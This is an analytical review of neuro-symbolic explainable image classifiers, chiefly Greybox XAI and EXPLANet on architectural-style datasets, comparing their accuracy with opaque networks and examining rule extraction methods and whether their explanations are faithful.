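With weights like these, one would expect more mistakes than the 2.35% the regression makes, so they may not be the whole model. An intercept that favoured Renaissance would help, although the equations in the paper don't include one. The weights are also surprisingly small, because training an accurate regression normally pushes its weights up until it gives the correct labels high probabilities. Bennetot and colleagues may have scaled them down for display, or added a penalty on large weights that the equations omit. The odds of 1.27 to 1 are therefore best taken as an illustration of how the system adds up evidence, since the actual probability could be quite different.

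### Accuracy against opaque networks

Bennetot and colleagues compared Greybox XAI with four networks that predict the class directly. MonuNet scored 83.11% on MonuMAI, far below Greybox XAI. The other three were stronger. ResNet-101 is the image network that also serves as the detector's encoder. The DeepLabv3+ classifier uses the detector's architecture, with the last layer changed to output a single class. DeiT-B is a transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. They used the largest version of DeiT-B at the highest available image resolution to make the comparison demanding.

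| Model | Accuracy on MonuMAI (%) | Accuracy on PASCAL-Part (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 96.48 | 90.85 |
| DeepLabv3+ classifier | 96.02 | 90.18 |
| ResNet-101 | 95.69 | 90.12 |
| Greybox XAI | 94.04 | 88.30 |

Bennetot and colleagues call this a slight loss of about 2.5 percentage points, which is how far Greybox XAI scores below DeiT-B on both collections. It scores between 1.6 and 2.0 points below the other two networks in the table. The DeepLabv3+ classifier is arguably the fairest comparison, since it differs from Greybox XAI mainly in not passing through a list of attributes. Based on that comparison, using the list lowers accuracy by about 2 points.

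The loss in accuracy looks larger as a ratio of error rates. On MonuMAI, Greybox XAI is wrong 5.96% of the time and DeiT-B 3.52%, so Greybox XAI makes about 1.7 times as many mistakes. It makes 1.5 times as many as the DeepLabv3+ classifier and 1.4 times as many as ResNet-101. On PASCAL-Part, where all the models make more mistakes, the ratios are between 1.2 and 1.3. The ratio is more useful to someone who has to deal with the mistakes, for example by paying an art historian to correct each one.

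Neither figure is very precise, because the test set was probably small. Bennetot and colleagues don't report its size, any repeated runs or any margins of error. Three of the four MonuMAI scores in the table match a whole number of correct answers out of 302 photographs, to within a hundredth of a percentage point. A test set of 302 would be almost exactly a fifth of the full collection, the share that Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues set aside for testing. If that was the size, Greybox XAI classified 284 photographs correctly, ResNet-101 got 289 and the DeepLabv3+ classifier 290. DeiT-B's score works out to between 291 and 292, so it may be an average of several runs.

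Greybox XAI therefore misclassified about seven more photographs than the best opaque network, DeiT-B. If both models classified the same photographs, this difference is statistically significant (less than a 5% probability of a gap this large by chance) only if DeiT-B misclassified at most one photograph that Greybox XAI got right. That would be an unusually close overlap between the mistakes of two very different models. The MonuMAI result alone is therefore compatible with no loss of accuracy.

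The results on PASCAL-Part make chance a less likely explanation, since Greybox XAI also trailed the same three networks there by a similar number of points. Those scores probably don't come from single runs on a fifth of the 1,448 photographs. One photograph would then be worth 0.34 points, but the DeepLabv3+ classifier and ResNet-101 differ by only 0.06. Either the test set was larger or the scores are averages, and in both cases the scores would vary less by chance. The two results together seem best explained by a small real loss in accuracy, though its size is uncertain.

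Greybox XAI also required more labeling work, which accuracy doesn't measure. The opaque networks needed only a style label for each photograph, while Greybox XAI needed those labels and thousands of boxes drawn by experts.

### Where the accuracy goes

The regression classifies 97.65% of facades correctly when it uses the annotators' lists, more than any of the opaque networks, and 94.04% when it uses the detector's lists. If the scores are comparable, imperfect detection accounts for 3.6 of the system's 6 percentage points of error. The remaining 2.35 points come from facades that the regression misclassifies even with a correct list. Bennetot and colleagues also attribute much of the gap to the detector, and suggest finding a way to let the classifier influence the detector's training.

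This would be encouraging for transparent models, since it means that fifteen yes-or-no attributes contain nearly all the information needed to name the style. But Bennetot and colleagues don't state whether they tested the regression on photographs it had not learned from, or what they averaged to get the score they call a mean accuracy. With only sixty weights and roughly 1,500 photographs, the regression can't have memorised much, so testing it on its training photographs would probably have exaggerated the score only slightly.

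A more serious concern is that the same experts labelled both the attributes and the styles. An expert who has recognised a building as Gothic knows which parts to look for, and may mark a worn or half-hidden pointed arch they would otherwise miss. If so, the experts' attribute lists partly reflect their judgement about style, and no detector working from pixels alone could fully match them. The accuracy lost to imperfect detection would then be less than 3.6 points, and part of that loss would be unavoidable.

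The list also leaves out information that better detection wouldn't restore. Bennetot and colleagues mention the number, size and position of the attributes, as well as abstract features that a network can use but that have no name. They propose adding size and position in future work. These omissions seem to matter little on MonuMAI, but they may matter more on PASCAL-Part, where an ordinary network can tell a cow from a sheep by its shape or coat. Bennetot and colleagues report no PASCAL-Part score for a regression with correct lists, so we can't separate the error due to detection from the error due to the omissions.

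Learning the weights from data also seems to matter. The fixed expert graph scored 54.79%, while a trained classifier that started from the same kind of detected parts scored up to 90.4%. That classifier was part of EXPLANet, the system that Bennetot and colleagues set out to improve on. The fixed graph adds the same amount to Baroque as to Renaissance for each rounded arch, lintelled doorway or porthole, and these make up 43% of the marked parts in the version of the collection that Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues used.

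### EXPLANet and the choice of baseline

EXPLANet, from the 2021 paper by Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, also detects parts and then classifies them, but it passes more information from one step to the next. Its detector is one of two standard object-finding networks, Faster R-CNN or RetinaNet. The detector proposes boxes in the photograph and gives each box a probability for every kind of part. EXPLANet adds these up over all $M$ boxes:

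$$v = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p'_m,$$

where $p'_m$ is the list of probabilities for box $m$. With Faster R-CNN, EXPLANet keeps only the highest probability in each box and sets the others to zero. With RetinaNet it keeps them all.

The result is a score for each kind of part rather than a yes or no. In one photograph the rounded arch scored 1.35 and the trefoil arch 0.2. The score reflects how many arches there are, but it can be ambiguous because several doubtful detections can add up to the same total as one or two confident ones. A small neural network with eleven intermediate units then predicts the style from the scores. The network is too complex for a person to understand its predictions from its weights, so Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues needed SHAP to explain them. Greybox XAI does not need this step because it uses logistic regression.

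EXPLANet seemed to show that an explainable model could also be more accurate. On MonuMAI it scored 86.8% with Faster R-CNN and 90.4% with RetinaNet, compared with 84.9% for a ResNet-101 that classified the photographs directly. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues concluded that detecting the parts helps the classifier focus on what matters. Their introduction reports an improvement of 3.6% over the state of the art, which was then MonuNet at 83.11%. They acknowledge that the comparison with MonuNet isn't fully fair, because its designers compressed it to run on phones.

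The comparison with ResNet-101 is also problematic because the reported accuracy of that architecture on MonuMAI varies widely. It was 84.9% in this comparison, but a year later Bennetot and colleagues reported 95.69%. EXPLANet's 90.4% is more than 5 points below the later result.

Neither paper explains the difference. Bennetot and colleagues had about 40% more photographs, which must have helped, but more data of the same kind seldom removes seven in ten mistakes. They may also have trained the network more carefully or started from better weights. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues started EXPLANet's detectors from weights trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, but they don't say what weights their ResNet-101 started from. A network trained from scratch on fewer than a thousand photographs usually does poorly.

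The baseline matters just as much when one compares each system with the ResNet-101 from its own paper:

| System | MonuMAI | PASCAL-Part |
|---|---|---|
| EXPLANet (2021) | 90.4% against 84.9%, a gain of 5.5 points | 82.4% against 87.2%, a loss of 4.8 points |
| Greybox XAI (2022) | 94.04% against 95.69%, a loss of 1.7 points | 88.30% against 90.12%, a loss of 1.8 points |

Three of the four comparisons show a loss, and the only gain depends on the 84.9% baseline and a small number of photographs. The 2021 MonuMAI scores match whole numbers out of 219 photographs, about a fifth of the 1,092. The RetinaNet version of EXPLANet classified 198 of these correctly, the Faster R-CNN version 190 and ResNet-101 186. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues attributed the loss on PASCAL-Part mainly to its labels, which use the same word for human and animal legs. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't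 make the gain on MonuMAI more reliable.

The same uncertainty affects the claim by Bennetot and colleagues that Greybox XAI is far more accurate than EXPLANet. They appear to have copied the EXPLANet scores from the 2021 paper, since the numbers are identical. On MonuMAI, those scores came from the smaller collection and a different test set. Greybox XAI scored 3.6 points more than EXPLANet on MonuMAI, but ResNet-101 improved by almost 11 points between the two papers with no change of architecture. Retraining EXPLANet under the 2022 conditions might have improved it as much. PASCAL-Part provides better evidence for the claim, because Greybox XAI beat EXPLANet by 5.9 points there while ResNet-101 improved by only 2.9, so about half of the advantage may come from Greybox XAI's design.

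## Accuracy comparisons across other ways of pairing a network with rules

Greybox XAI scored roughly two points below comparable opaque networks. Reported results for other pairings range from no loss to a loss of 26 points, with a few gains. The meaning of these numbers depends on which part of each system gives the final answer. When the network gives the answer and a transparent model only explains it, accuracy can't change. When extracted rules replace the network, the loss is the difference in accuracy between the rules and the network they came from. When the system has to reach its answer through attributes or a layer of learned logic, the fair comparison is with a network without that restriction.

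Scores from different papers can rarely be compared directly. Stan and colleagues sorted 273 studies into 79 that extract symbolic knowledge from networks, 71 that insert it during training and 123 hybrids, and found that evaluation practices differ widely. A rule set's score is therefore most informative when compared with the score of a network that the same researchers trained on the same data.

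### Networks that answer while a partner explains

*The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes networks paired with case-based reasoning, a method that handles a new problem by finding similar old ones. Both modules use the same dataset and run side by side, and the case-based module stores facts but no rules. If the network predicts the price of a house, the case-based module retrieves the most similar houses from the training data, and their prices serve as the explanation.

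To explain the network and not just the housing market, the module has to measure similarity in the way the network weighs the inputs. For a new house $q$ and a stored house $c$, a suitable distance is

$$d(q,c) = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,(q_j - c_j)^2},$$

where $w_j$ is the importance of feature $j$ to the network. If the network's prices depend mainly on location, a large weight on location makes the module retrieve houses from the same district. Equal weights might retrieve houses of the same size from across town, which would be a poor guide to the network's calculation.

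The accuracy is that of the network itself, so the open question is which weights describe the network best. Some methods derive one set of weights for all inputs, and others derive a new set for each input. One method from 2005 fits a linear model around each input, much as LIME does, and uses its coefficients as the weights. Kenny and Keane (2019) tested several methods in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning*, and their own, which uses each feature's contribution to the prediction, did best.

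In one of Keane and Kenny's examples, an image network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The retrieved cases are training images labeled 0 that look very like a 6, which makes the mistake understandable. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) surveyed 90 articles on hybrid systems and found only 21 distinct systems like this one, in which the network makes the prediction and the case-based module explains it. In most of the other systems, the network supplied features or weights and the case-based module made the prediction, so accuracy could change.

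A system can also keep the network's answer and explain it with a rule, which leaves accuracy unchanged. FLUENT, which *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) evaluates, does this for image classifiers. On a synthetic benchmark, two versions of the same network both labelled more than 94% of images correctly, but FLUENT found the right rule 93.7% of the time with the first and 54.0% with the second. The second version recognised the concepts in the rules with 56.9% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the first.

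The same experiments also tested using the rule's label instead of the network's. Accuracy would have risen from 39.0% to 85.3% for one weak classifier on the synthetic images, but it would have fallen for every network tested on photographs of bees.

### Rules that take the network's place

*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge. Some use a network's weights and activations, and others use only its outputs. *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction* (Setiono and Liu, 1995) presents an early example of the first kind, an algorithm for small networks with one hidden layer.

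The algorithm first trains the network with a penalty on large weights, so that connections the task doesn't need shrink towards zero. It then deletes weak connections for as long as the network stays accurate. Suppose this leaves one hidden unit with three yes-or-no inputs: pointed arch (weight 2), trefoil arch (weight 1.5) and Solomonic column (weight −2). The unit adds the weights of the parts that are present and applies the function tanh, which maps the total to a value between −1 and 1. Four of the eight combinations give values between 0.90 and 1.00, and the other four give 0 or less.

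Next, the algorithm groups nearby values and replaces each group with a single value, after checking that the network still classifies the training data accurately. Here two groups are enough, "high" and "low". The algorithm then writes one set of rules from the hidden values to the output (if the unit is high, the building is Gothic) and another from the inputs to the hidden values. The unit is high if the facade has both arches, or either arch without a Solomonic column. Substituting one set into the other removes the hidden unit and leaves three rules:

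- If there is a pointed arch and a trefoil arch, the building is Gothic.
- If there is a pointed arch and no Solomonic column, the building is Gothic.
- If there is a trefoil arch and no Solomonic column, the building is Gothic.

Setiono and Liu reported that such rules preserved the high accuracy of the original networks and were comparable with decision trees in accuracy, number and length. Such rules are hard to extract from units with many inputs because the number of input combinations doubles with every input, so a unit with twenty yes-or-no inputs has more than a million. In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, Setiono (1997) addressed this by training a small new network to reproduce the unit's grouped values, pruning it, and repeating the process until every unit had few inputs. This can work only where pruning leaves a sparse network, and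 image networks with millions of weights are far from sparse.

TREPAN, the method that Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced in the same period, ignores the weights and uses the network as an oracle, a source that will label any input on request. It builds a decision tree, which sorts an input through a series of tests until it reaches a label. First the network relabels the training examples, so that the tree learns the network's answers instead of the true ones. TREPAN then repeatedly expands the point in the tree with the highest value of

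$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at point $n$ and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A point that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.04. One that only 10% reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

Ordinary tree learners run short of data towards the bottom of a tree, because each test divides the examples further. TREPAN generates examples that satisfy all the tests so far and uses the network to label them, so it always has at least 1,000 examples for choosing the next test. The tests can take the form "at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions", which would reduce the three Gothic rules to the single test "at least two of pointed arch, trefoil arch and no Solomonic column". A weakness is that TREPAN draws each feature's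 value separately, so some generated examples may combine values that never occur together.

| Task | Network | TREPAN tree | Tree learned from data alone (C4.5) | TREPAN's agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

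The trees were 1.4 to 3.0 points less accurate than the networks but more accurate than the trees learned directly from the data on every task, although the advantage on promoters was not statistically significant. A network can therefore be worth training even if only the rules will be used. The promoter results also show that similar accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity, since the tree was only 3 points less accurate than the network but disagreed with it on 14.3% of the examples. Each example has two possible answers, so either the tree or the network was right in every disagreement, and the tree was right in about four out of ten.

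### Four rules for breast cancer and eight for diabetes

Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) follow the same general plan in *From MLPs to Logic*. They train a small network on medical measurements, fit a decision tree to its predictions and convert the tree into if-then rules. They then compile the rules into a second network with a fixed structure. This network multiplies the truth values of the conditions within a rule and combines two rules for the same diagnosis with the formula $P(A) + P(B) - P(A)P(B)$.

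On the Wisconsin Breast Cancer dataset, which has 569 cases with thirty measurements each, the original network reached 94% accuracy and the fourteen extracted rules reached 89%. Alsowail and colleagues then ranked the rules by their Shapley values, which measure a rule's average contribution across all possible combinations with the others. The top four rules alone reached 92%. On the Diabetes Health Indicators dataset, the network reached 77%, all 31 rules reached 72%, and a selection of eight reached 73%.

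Deleting rules improved accuracy, which is odd. In a decision tree, each case follows one path to one label, so rules that describe complete paths can't conflict. But all complete paths begin with the same test, and two of the fourteen cancer rules have just one condition each, on different measurements, so at least one of them must be a shortened path. Shortened rules can conflict, which does no harm if a program tries them in a fixed order and stops at the first that applies, but the compiled network combines them without regard to order. Some of the initial drop from 94% to 89% may therefore come from the translation rather than the tree, and deleting rules may have reversed that part of the drop.

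The way the rules were chosen may also have inflated some of the results. In a separate experiment, Alsowail and colleagues removed each rule, pair of rules and triple of rules in turn from the cancer set. Of the 469 resulting versions, the best had eleven rules and 92% accuracy. They don't state which cases they used to score these versions, but they may have used the test set. The accuracies they list for removing single rules all match whole numbers out of 171 to within a thousandth, and 171 is 30% of the 569 cases, a common share to set aside for testing. If they chose the best version by its test score, some of its advantage is luck. This concern applies less to the four-rule version, because it came from the Shapley ranking. On 171 cases, that version would classify only two to four fewer patients correctly than the original network.

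Other ways of choosing rules did worse. Selecting rules by the importance of the measurements in them gave 90% accuracy with five cancer rules but 66% with eleven diabetes rules. The cancer rules are also very unequal in importance, and accuracy fell to 36% without the main rule for benign tumours.

### Networks designed for exact extraction

Extracting rules loses no accuracy if engineers build the network so that its rules can be computed exactly. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) describes a network in which each filter has at most nine yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. A program can run a filter on every possible combination of inputs, at most $2^9 = 512$, record the results in a truth table and convert the table into the shortest equivalent formula. Together, the formulas give the same answers as the network on every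 input.

Any loss of accuracy then comes from the restrictions on the network. Benamira and colleagues reported that their system outperformed most interpretable models on five ordinary datasets, but matched deep networks and XGBoost, a strong method that combines many decision trees, on only two. There can also be too many exact rules to read. Two DNA datasets, each with more than 20,000 features, needed about 1,000 and 9,000 rules.

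### Answers that pass through attributes or learned logic

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of attributes and then predicts the label from that list alone, as Greybox XAI does. Engineers can train the two parts separately, or together with a combined loss such as

$$L = L_{\text{label}}\big(h(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{attributes}}\big(g(x_i),\, s_i\big),$$

where $g$ predicts the attributes, $h$ predicts the label and $\lambda$ sets how much correct attributes matter relative to correct labels. Joint training lets the label errors improve the attribute detector, which the yes-or-no list in Greybox XAI prevents. It usually requires graded attribute scores, and these can carry extra information about the label (concept leakage).

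Recent papers on systems of this type report little or no loss of accuracy. *FaCT* (2025) tests networks whose answers depend on a sparse set of concepts learned during training rather than listed by annotators. On ImageNet, a standard 1,000-class dataset, accuracy fell by less than 3% compared with the same networks without the concepts. Those baselines were B-cos networks, which are already designed for explanation, so the loss against the best opaque networks could be larger. *ASCENT-ViT* (Sinha et al.) attaches a concept-based classifier to standard vision transformers, tests it on five datasets, and reports improved predictions.

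*Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks* (Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues, 2023) describes Logic Explained Networks, which take attributes with values between 0 and 1 and produce logical formulas. A penalty during training encourages the network to use few attributes. For a single input, the formula joins the relevant attributes with "and", counting an attribute as true if its value is above 0.5. For a whole class, the method uses "or" to join the formulas that occur most often in the training data. Some versions keep a formula only if it improves accuracy on a separate validation set.

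Ciravegna and colleagues offer three versions, which place the cost of explanation in different places:

- The ψ network limits every unit to a few inputs, with two to nine recommended. A program can then write a formula for each unit, but classification performance is low.
- The entropy network restricts only the first layer. Accuracy is high, and each class has its own short list of attributes.
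- The ReLU network keeps its full structure and can reach state-of-the-art accuracy. Its pruning applies to one input at a time, so it gives little general insight into the model.

The entropy network gives attribute $j$ a share of attention for class $i$,

$$\alpha_j^i = \frac{\exp(\gamma_j^i/\tau)}{\sum_l \exp(\gamma_l^i/\tau)},$$

where $\gamma_j^i$ is the total size of the weights leaving the attribute and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. If three attributes have totals of 3, 1 and 1 and the temperature is 1, the first gets 79% of the attention. At a temperature of 0.5 it gets 96%. Training favours such lopsided shares because they lead to shorter formulas.

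Other networks learn the rules themselves, in layers that compute graded versions of "and" and "or". Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, found that their models performed similarly to ordinary networks and handled tasks with 200 classes on which a purely symbolic rule learner failed. But the rules taken from such a network may not match its accuracy. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) compares several of these methods on three-by-three grids of handwritten digits that stand for X, O and blank. DLN failed when converted into strict true-or-false rules, and MLLP produced less accurate rules than the paper's new method.

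### Rules read from the filters of image networks

NeSyFOLD reads rules from the filters of an image network, as in the example of the sky and the desert road, so it needs no list of attributes from annotators. A threshold turns each filter's response to a photograph into a 1 or a 0. A rule learner called FOLD-SE-M then searches for conditions that cover many photographs of one class and few of the others, and adds exceptions where a rule covers too many photographs from other classes. A program names each filter by comparing the areas the filter responds to with outlines of objects. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a typical rule, which classifies a photograph as a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow but no sink.

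In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the lost accuracy to the threshold. A threshold of 5 gives responses of 4.9 and 5.1 opposite values but gives 5.1 and 20 the same value. Ordinary training does not push the network's responses away from the threshold. On seven sets of images, the best earlier version of NeSyFOLD averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 90% for the networks. When classifying ten kinds of room, it reached 44%, compared with 70% for the network.

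Their remedy is to train the filters to give values close to 0 or 1. They assign a few filters to each class, five in the smaller datasets and twenty in the larger ones. An added loss pushes those filters towards 1 on photographs of their class and all other filters towards 0. Choosing the filters at random worked best. The rules then averaged 87% accuracy, while the networks stayed at 90%, and the rule sets shrank from 36 conditions to 17.

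The accuracy gap averages 3 points but varies widely between datasets. On the four sets with two or three kinds of scene, the rules were about 1 point more accurate than the network. With five kinds of room, the rules reached 75% and the network 85%, and with ten kinds, the rules reached 61% and the network 69%. On 43 kinds of German traffic sign, the rules reached 95% and the network 98%.

The rules still averaged 79% accuracy when Padalkar and colleagues dropped the usual classification loss and trained with the new loss alone. They found this remarkable, but it is less surprising because the new loss also uses the class labels to determine which filters should be active. The filters learn to indicate the class, and the rules mainly depend on which ones are on.

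In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) extended the method to vision transformers, which have no filters of this kind. They replaced the final layer with 128 units trained to be active rarely, to stay close to 0 or 1, and to respond similarly to images of the same class. The resulting system, NeSyViT, averaged 98% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for an unmodified transformer. It scored 94% to the transformer's 76% on ten kinds of room, and 98% to its 99% on traffic signs.

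These results can't show that rules improve accuracy, because the two systems also differ in training. The loss that pulls images of the same class together may well raise accuracy by itself. A fairer baseline would be a transformer trained with that loss and an ordinary final layer. An 18-point gain is also surprising on an image set where the system must distinguish bedrooms from hotel rooms and offices from home offices.

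The rules are very short, partly because the units already do much of the classifying. The seven datasets have 9.9 classes on average, and NeSyViT used an average of 10.1 rules and 10.3 different units, or about one rule and one unit per class. For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, the first rule is that a photograph with a bed shows a bedroom. The unit named for beds does respond to them, but Padalkar and Gupta found that the other two units in the rules responded to mixed features and that their names could be misleading. The training doesn't require a unit to represent an object, so a unit could simply detect kitchens, and the rule "kitchen if this unit is active" would then be accurate but explain almost nothing.

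### Where accuracy holds and where it falls

The table gives the change in percentage points from each study's own baseline network. Some studies count conditions or decision points instead of rules.

| Design and data | What answers | Accuracy change | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with similar cases (Keane and Kenny) | Network | None | None |
| TREPAN, four tasks (Craven and Shavlik) | Decision tree | −1.4 to −3.0 | 9 to 12 decision points |
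| Selected rules, breast cancer (Alsowail and colleagues) | Rules | −2 | 4 |
| Selected rules, diabetes (Alsowail and colleagues) | Rules | −4 | 8 |
| Filter rules, three kinds of room (Padalkar and colleagues) | Rules | +1 | 7 conditions |
| Filter rules, five kinds of room (Padalkar and colleagues) | Rules | −10 | 8 conditions |
| Filter rules, 43 traffic signs (Padalkar and colleagues) | Rules | −3 | 43 conditions |
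| NeSyViT, ten kinds of room (Padalkar and Gupta) | Rules | +18 | 10 |
| NeSyViT, 43 traffic signs (Padalkar and Gupta) | Rules | −1 | 43 |

The filter rules lose 3 points of accuracy on 43 traffic signs and 10 points on five kinds of room, so the number of classes doesn't explain the loss. Designers make traffic signs easy to tell apart, so a few yes-or-no signals can identify each one. Living rooms and dining rooms share much of their furniture and often differ only in how much of it there is or how it is arranged, and those differences are lost in a yes-or-no list. The loss is close to zero when a short list of yes-or-no signals separates the classes or when training shapes the signals for that purpose, and it grows when the classes look alike and a program sets the cut-offs after the network is trained.

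## Tests of whether the explanation describes what the network does

Accuracy is how often a system's answers are right. Fidelity is how often a set of rules gives the same answer as the network it explains, right or wrong. Faithfulness is whether the stated reasons produced the answer, and high accuracy and fidelity don't guarantee it.

### Agreement for different reasons

Suppose a network sorts 1,000 photographs of buildings into Gothic and non-Gothic, and has learned to answer "Gothic" whenever the stone is grey. A developer explains its answers with the rule that a building is Gothic if it has a pointed arch. In this collection, the Gothic buildings are exactly those with grey stone or a pointed arch.

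| | Grey stone | Other stone |
|---|---|---|
| **Pointed arch** | 480 | 30 |
| **No pointed arch** | 20 | 470 |

The rule classifies 980 of the 1,000 photographs correctly and the network 970. They agree on 950, so fidelity is 95%. Yet the rule never gives the network's reason. Both classify 480 photographs as Gothic, but the rule uses the pointed arches and the network uses the grey stone. More photographs of the same kind would not reveal this difference, because grey stone and pointed arches would still occur together. The developer could reveal it by recolouring the stone in those 480 photographs and leaving the arches unchanged. The rule would still classify all of them as Gothic, while the network would no longer classify any of them as Gothic.

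A similar gap affects the system in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2021). The researchers trained three networks to recognise types of train in simple drawings, then trained small classifiers to detect concepts such as "long train" from each network's internal activity. A reasoner combined the detected concepts with an external knowledge base to justify the network's answer. Depending on the network, 85.5% to 94.2% of the drawings received only correct justifications, meaning that the concepts were true of the drawing. However, a classifier may detect a concept from a network's activity even if the concept plays no part in the answer. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite concede that their justifications are plausible accounts that may not describe how the network reached its answer.

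### What Greybox XAI's criteria cover

In Greybox XAI, the regression's weights both calculate the style from the attribute list and explain the result, so the explanation of this step can't differ from the calculation. Bennetot and colleagues set three criteria for a good explanation. It is objective if it contains symbols or relationships, intrinsic if it depends only on the model's own inputs, labels, parameters and operations, and valid if an expert in the field would give it. They add that it should include enough distinguishing details to be complete.

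Only the intrinsic criterion concerns faithfulness. An explanation can be objective even if its reasons are false, because it still contains symbols. Validity mostly measures the quality of the model's reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, "it is a rabbit because it has a carrot" is invalid. But if a network recognised rabbits by their carrots, that explanation would be faithful, and a valid explanation about droopy ears would be false.

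LIME fails the intrinsic criterion because it explains a substitute model. The regression's explanation passes, although Bennetot and colleagues concede that the detector stays opaque. The criterion excludes material from outside the model but doesn't require an explanation to include everything that affected the prediction. An explanation that mentions arches can therefore pass while omitting all the detector's calculations. For example, the detector might label a blurred arch as pointed because the rest of the building looks Gothic. The user would then read that the building is Gothic because of the arch, when the influence ran partly the other way.

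### An exact match with the art historians

To test validity, Bennetot and colleagues drew a graph from the regression, linking an attribute to a style wherever the weight was above zero. They compared it with a graph of the art historians' knowledge using graph edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one graph into the other. The distance was zero, so they concluded that the explanations matched those the experts would have given, provided the detector was right.

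The match is not trivial, because the regression learned only from attribute lists and styles, and with fifteen attributes and four styles there were sixty places where an edge could have been wrong. But the graph doesn't show how large the weights are. The edge from the rounded arch to Renaissance stands for a weight of 0.01, and the one from the serliana for 0.14. Even the almost useless triangular pediment has an edge. The graph also leaves out negative weights. An ogee arch has a weight of −0.38 for Renaissance, more than twice the size of the serliana's positive weight, but it has no edge to Renaissance, just as if its weight were zero.

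Two classifiers with the same graph can therefore disagree. For example, the experts' scheme and the regression classify a facade with a rounded arch and a triangular pediment differently. The classifier that counted the experts' edges directly had low accuracy, which also suggests that the graph leaves out much of what makes the regression accurate.

Even the sign of a weight can be arbitrary. The regression's probabilities depend only on differences between the styles' totals, so subtracting 0.02 from all four weights of the rounded arch doesn't change any prediction. But it changes the Renaissance weight from 0.01 to −0.01, which removes an edge and raises the edit distance to 1. A penalty on large weights, if the training included one, would normally determine the signs.

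The test also doesn't cover the detector, because the regression learned from the annotators' lists. The distance would be zero even if the detector marked attributes at random. Agreement with experts is also different from faithfulness. If the regression had learned a bad rule, a graph that showed the rule faithfully would have scored worse, and an explanation copied from a textbook would have scored perfectly. The same limit applies to SHAP GED, which Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues used to measure disagreement with the experts' scheme.

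### Photographs with detection errors

Bennetot and colleagues present three kinds of detection error, with one photograph of each. In the first, the detector misses five occurrences of an attribute but finds others, so the attribute list doesn't change. The style and the sentence are still correct, and only the map shown to the user is incomplete.

In the second, the detector misses one attribute, but the attributes it finds are enough for the correct answer, Gothic. What the explanation states is true, but Bennetot and colleagues admit that a non-expert can't easily judge whether it is complete, because the missing attribute may have been essential.

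In the third, the detector marks three attributes that the building doesn't have, and the regression predicts the wrong style. They call this explanation invalid and misleading. It accurately describes the regression, which did add up the weights of those attributes, but it is wrong about the building. A user who checks the map may notice the false attributes, which an ordinary network would not display.

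None of their examples shows a falsely detected attribute leading to the right style. Suppose the detector marks a horseshoe arch on a wall that has none, because the tiles resemble those around horseshoe arches in its training photographs. If the building is Hispanic-Muslim, the prediction counts as correct even though the arch given as the reason isn't in the photograph. Bennetot and colleagues don't report how often any of these errors occurs. They could have counted them, since MonuMAI's annotations list the attributes in each photograph.

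Researchers have to change the picture itself to find out what a detector responds to. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite moved a grey square across their drawings of trains and recorded how the output of each concept classifier changed. In one drawing, the score for "passenger car" fell when the square covered the car. They judged by eye that the results made sense for 94% of the images. This is good evidence that the classifiers used the right region, but it can't show which feature within the region mattered. The drawings are also much simpler than photographs of facades.

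Another approach is to name the units inside a detector, but a name can be misleading. In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues point out that most research checks only whether a unit responds when the named concept is present. Suppose a unit called "sky" responds to 90 of 100 photographs with sky and to 300 of 900 without. It would do well on that check, but only 23% of the photographs it responds to contain sky. Dalal and colleagues attach an error margin to each name so that users can see how far to trust it.

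### Information hidden in attribute scores

Unlike Greybox XAI, many concept bottleneck models pass graded attribute scores to the classifier and train the attribute detector and classifier together. Suppose the detector gives pointed arches a score of 0.95 on Gothic buildings and 0.60 on other buildings that have them. Both scores correctly indicate that the arch is present, but the classifier can use the difference to tell the styles apart. The explanation "because it has a pointed arch" then leaves out the real basis of the answer. This problem is called concept leakage, and it occurs when attribute scores carry information about the answer beyond what the attribute names describe.

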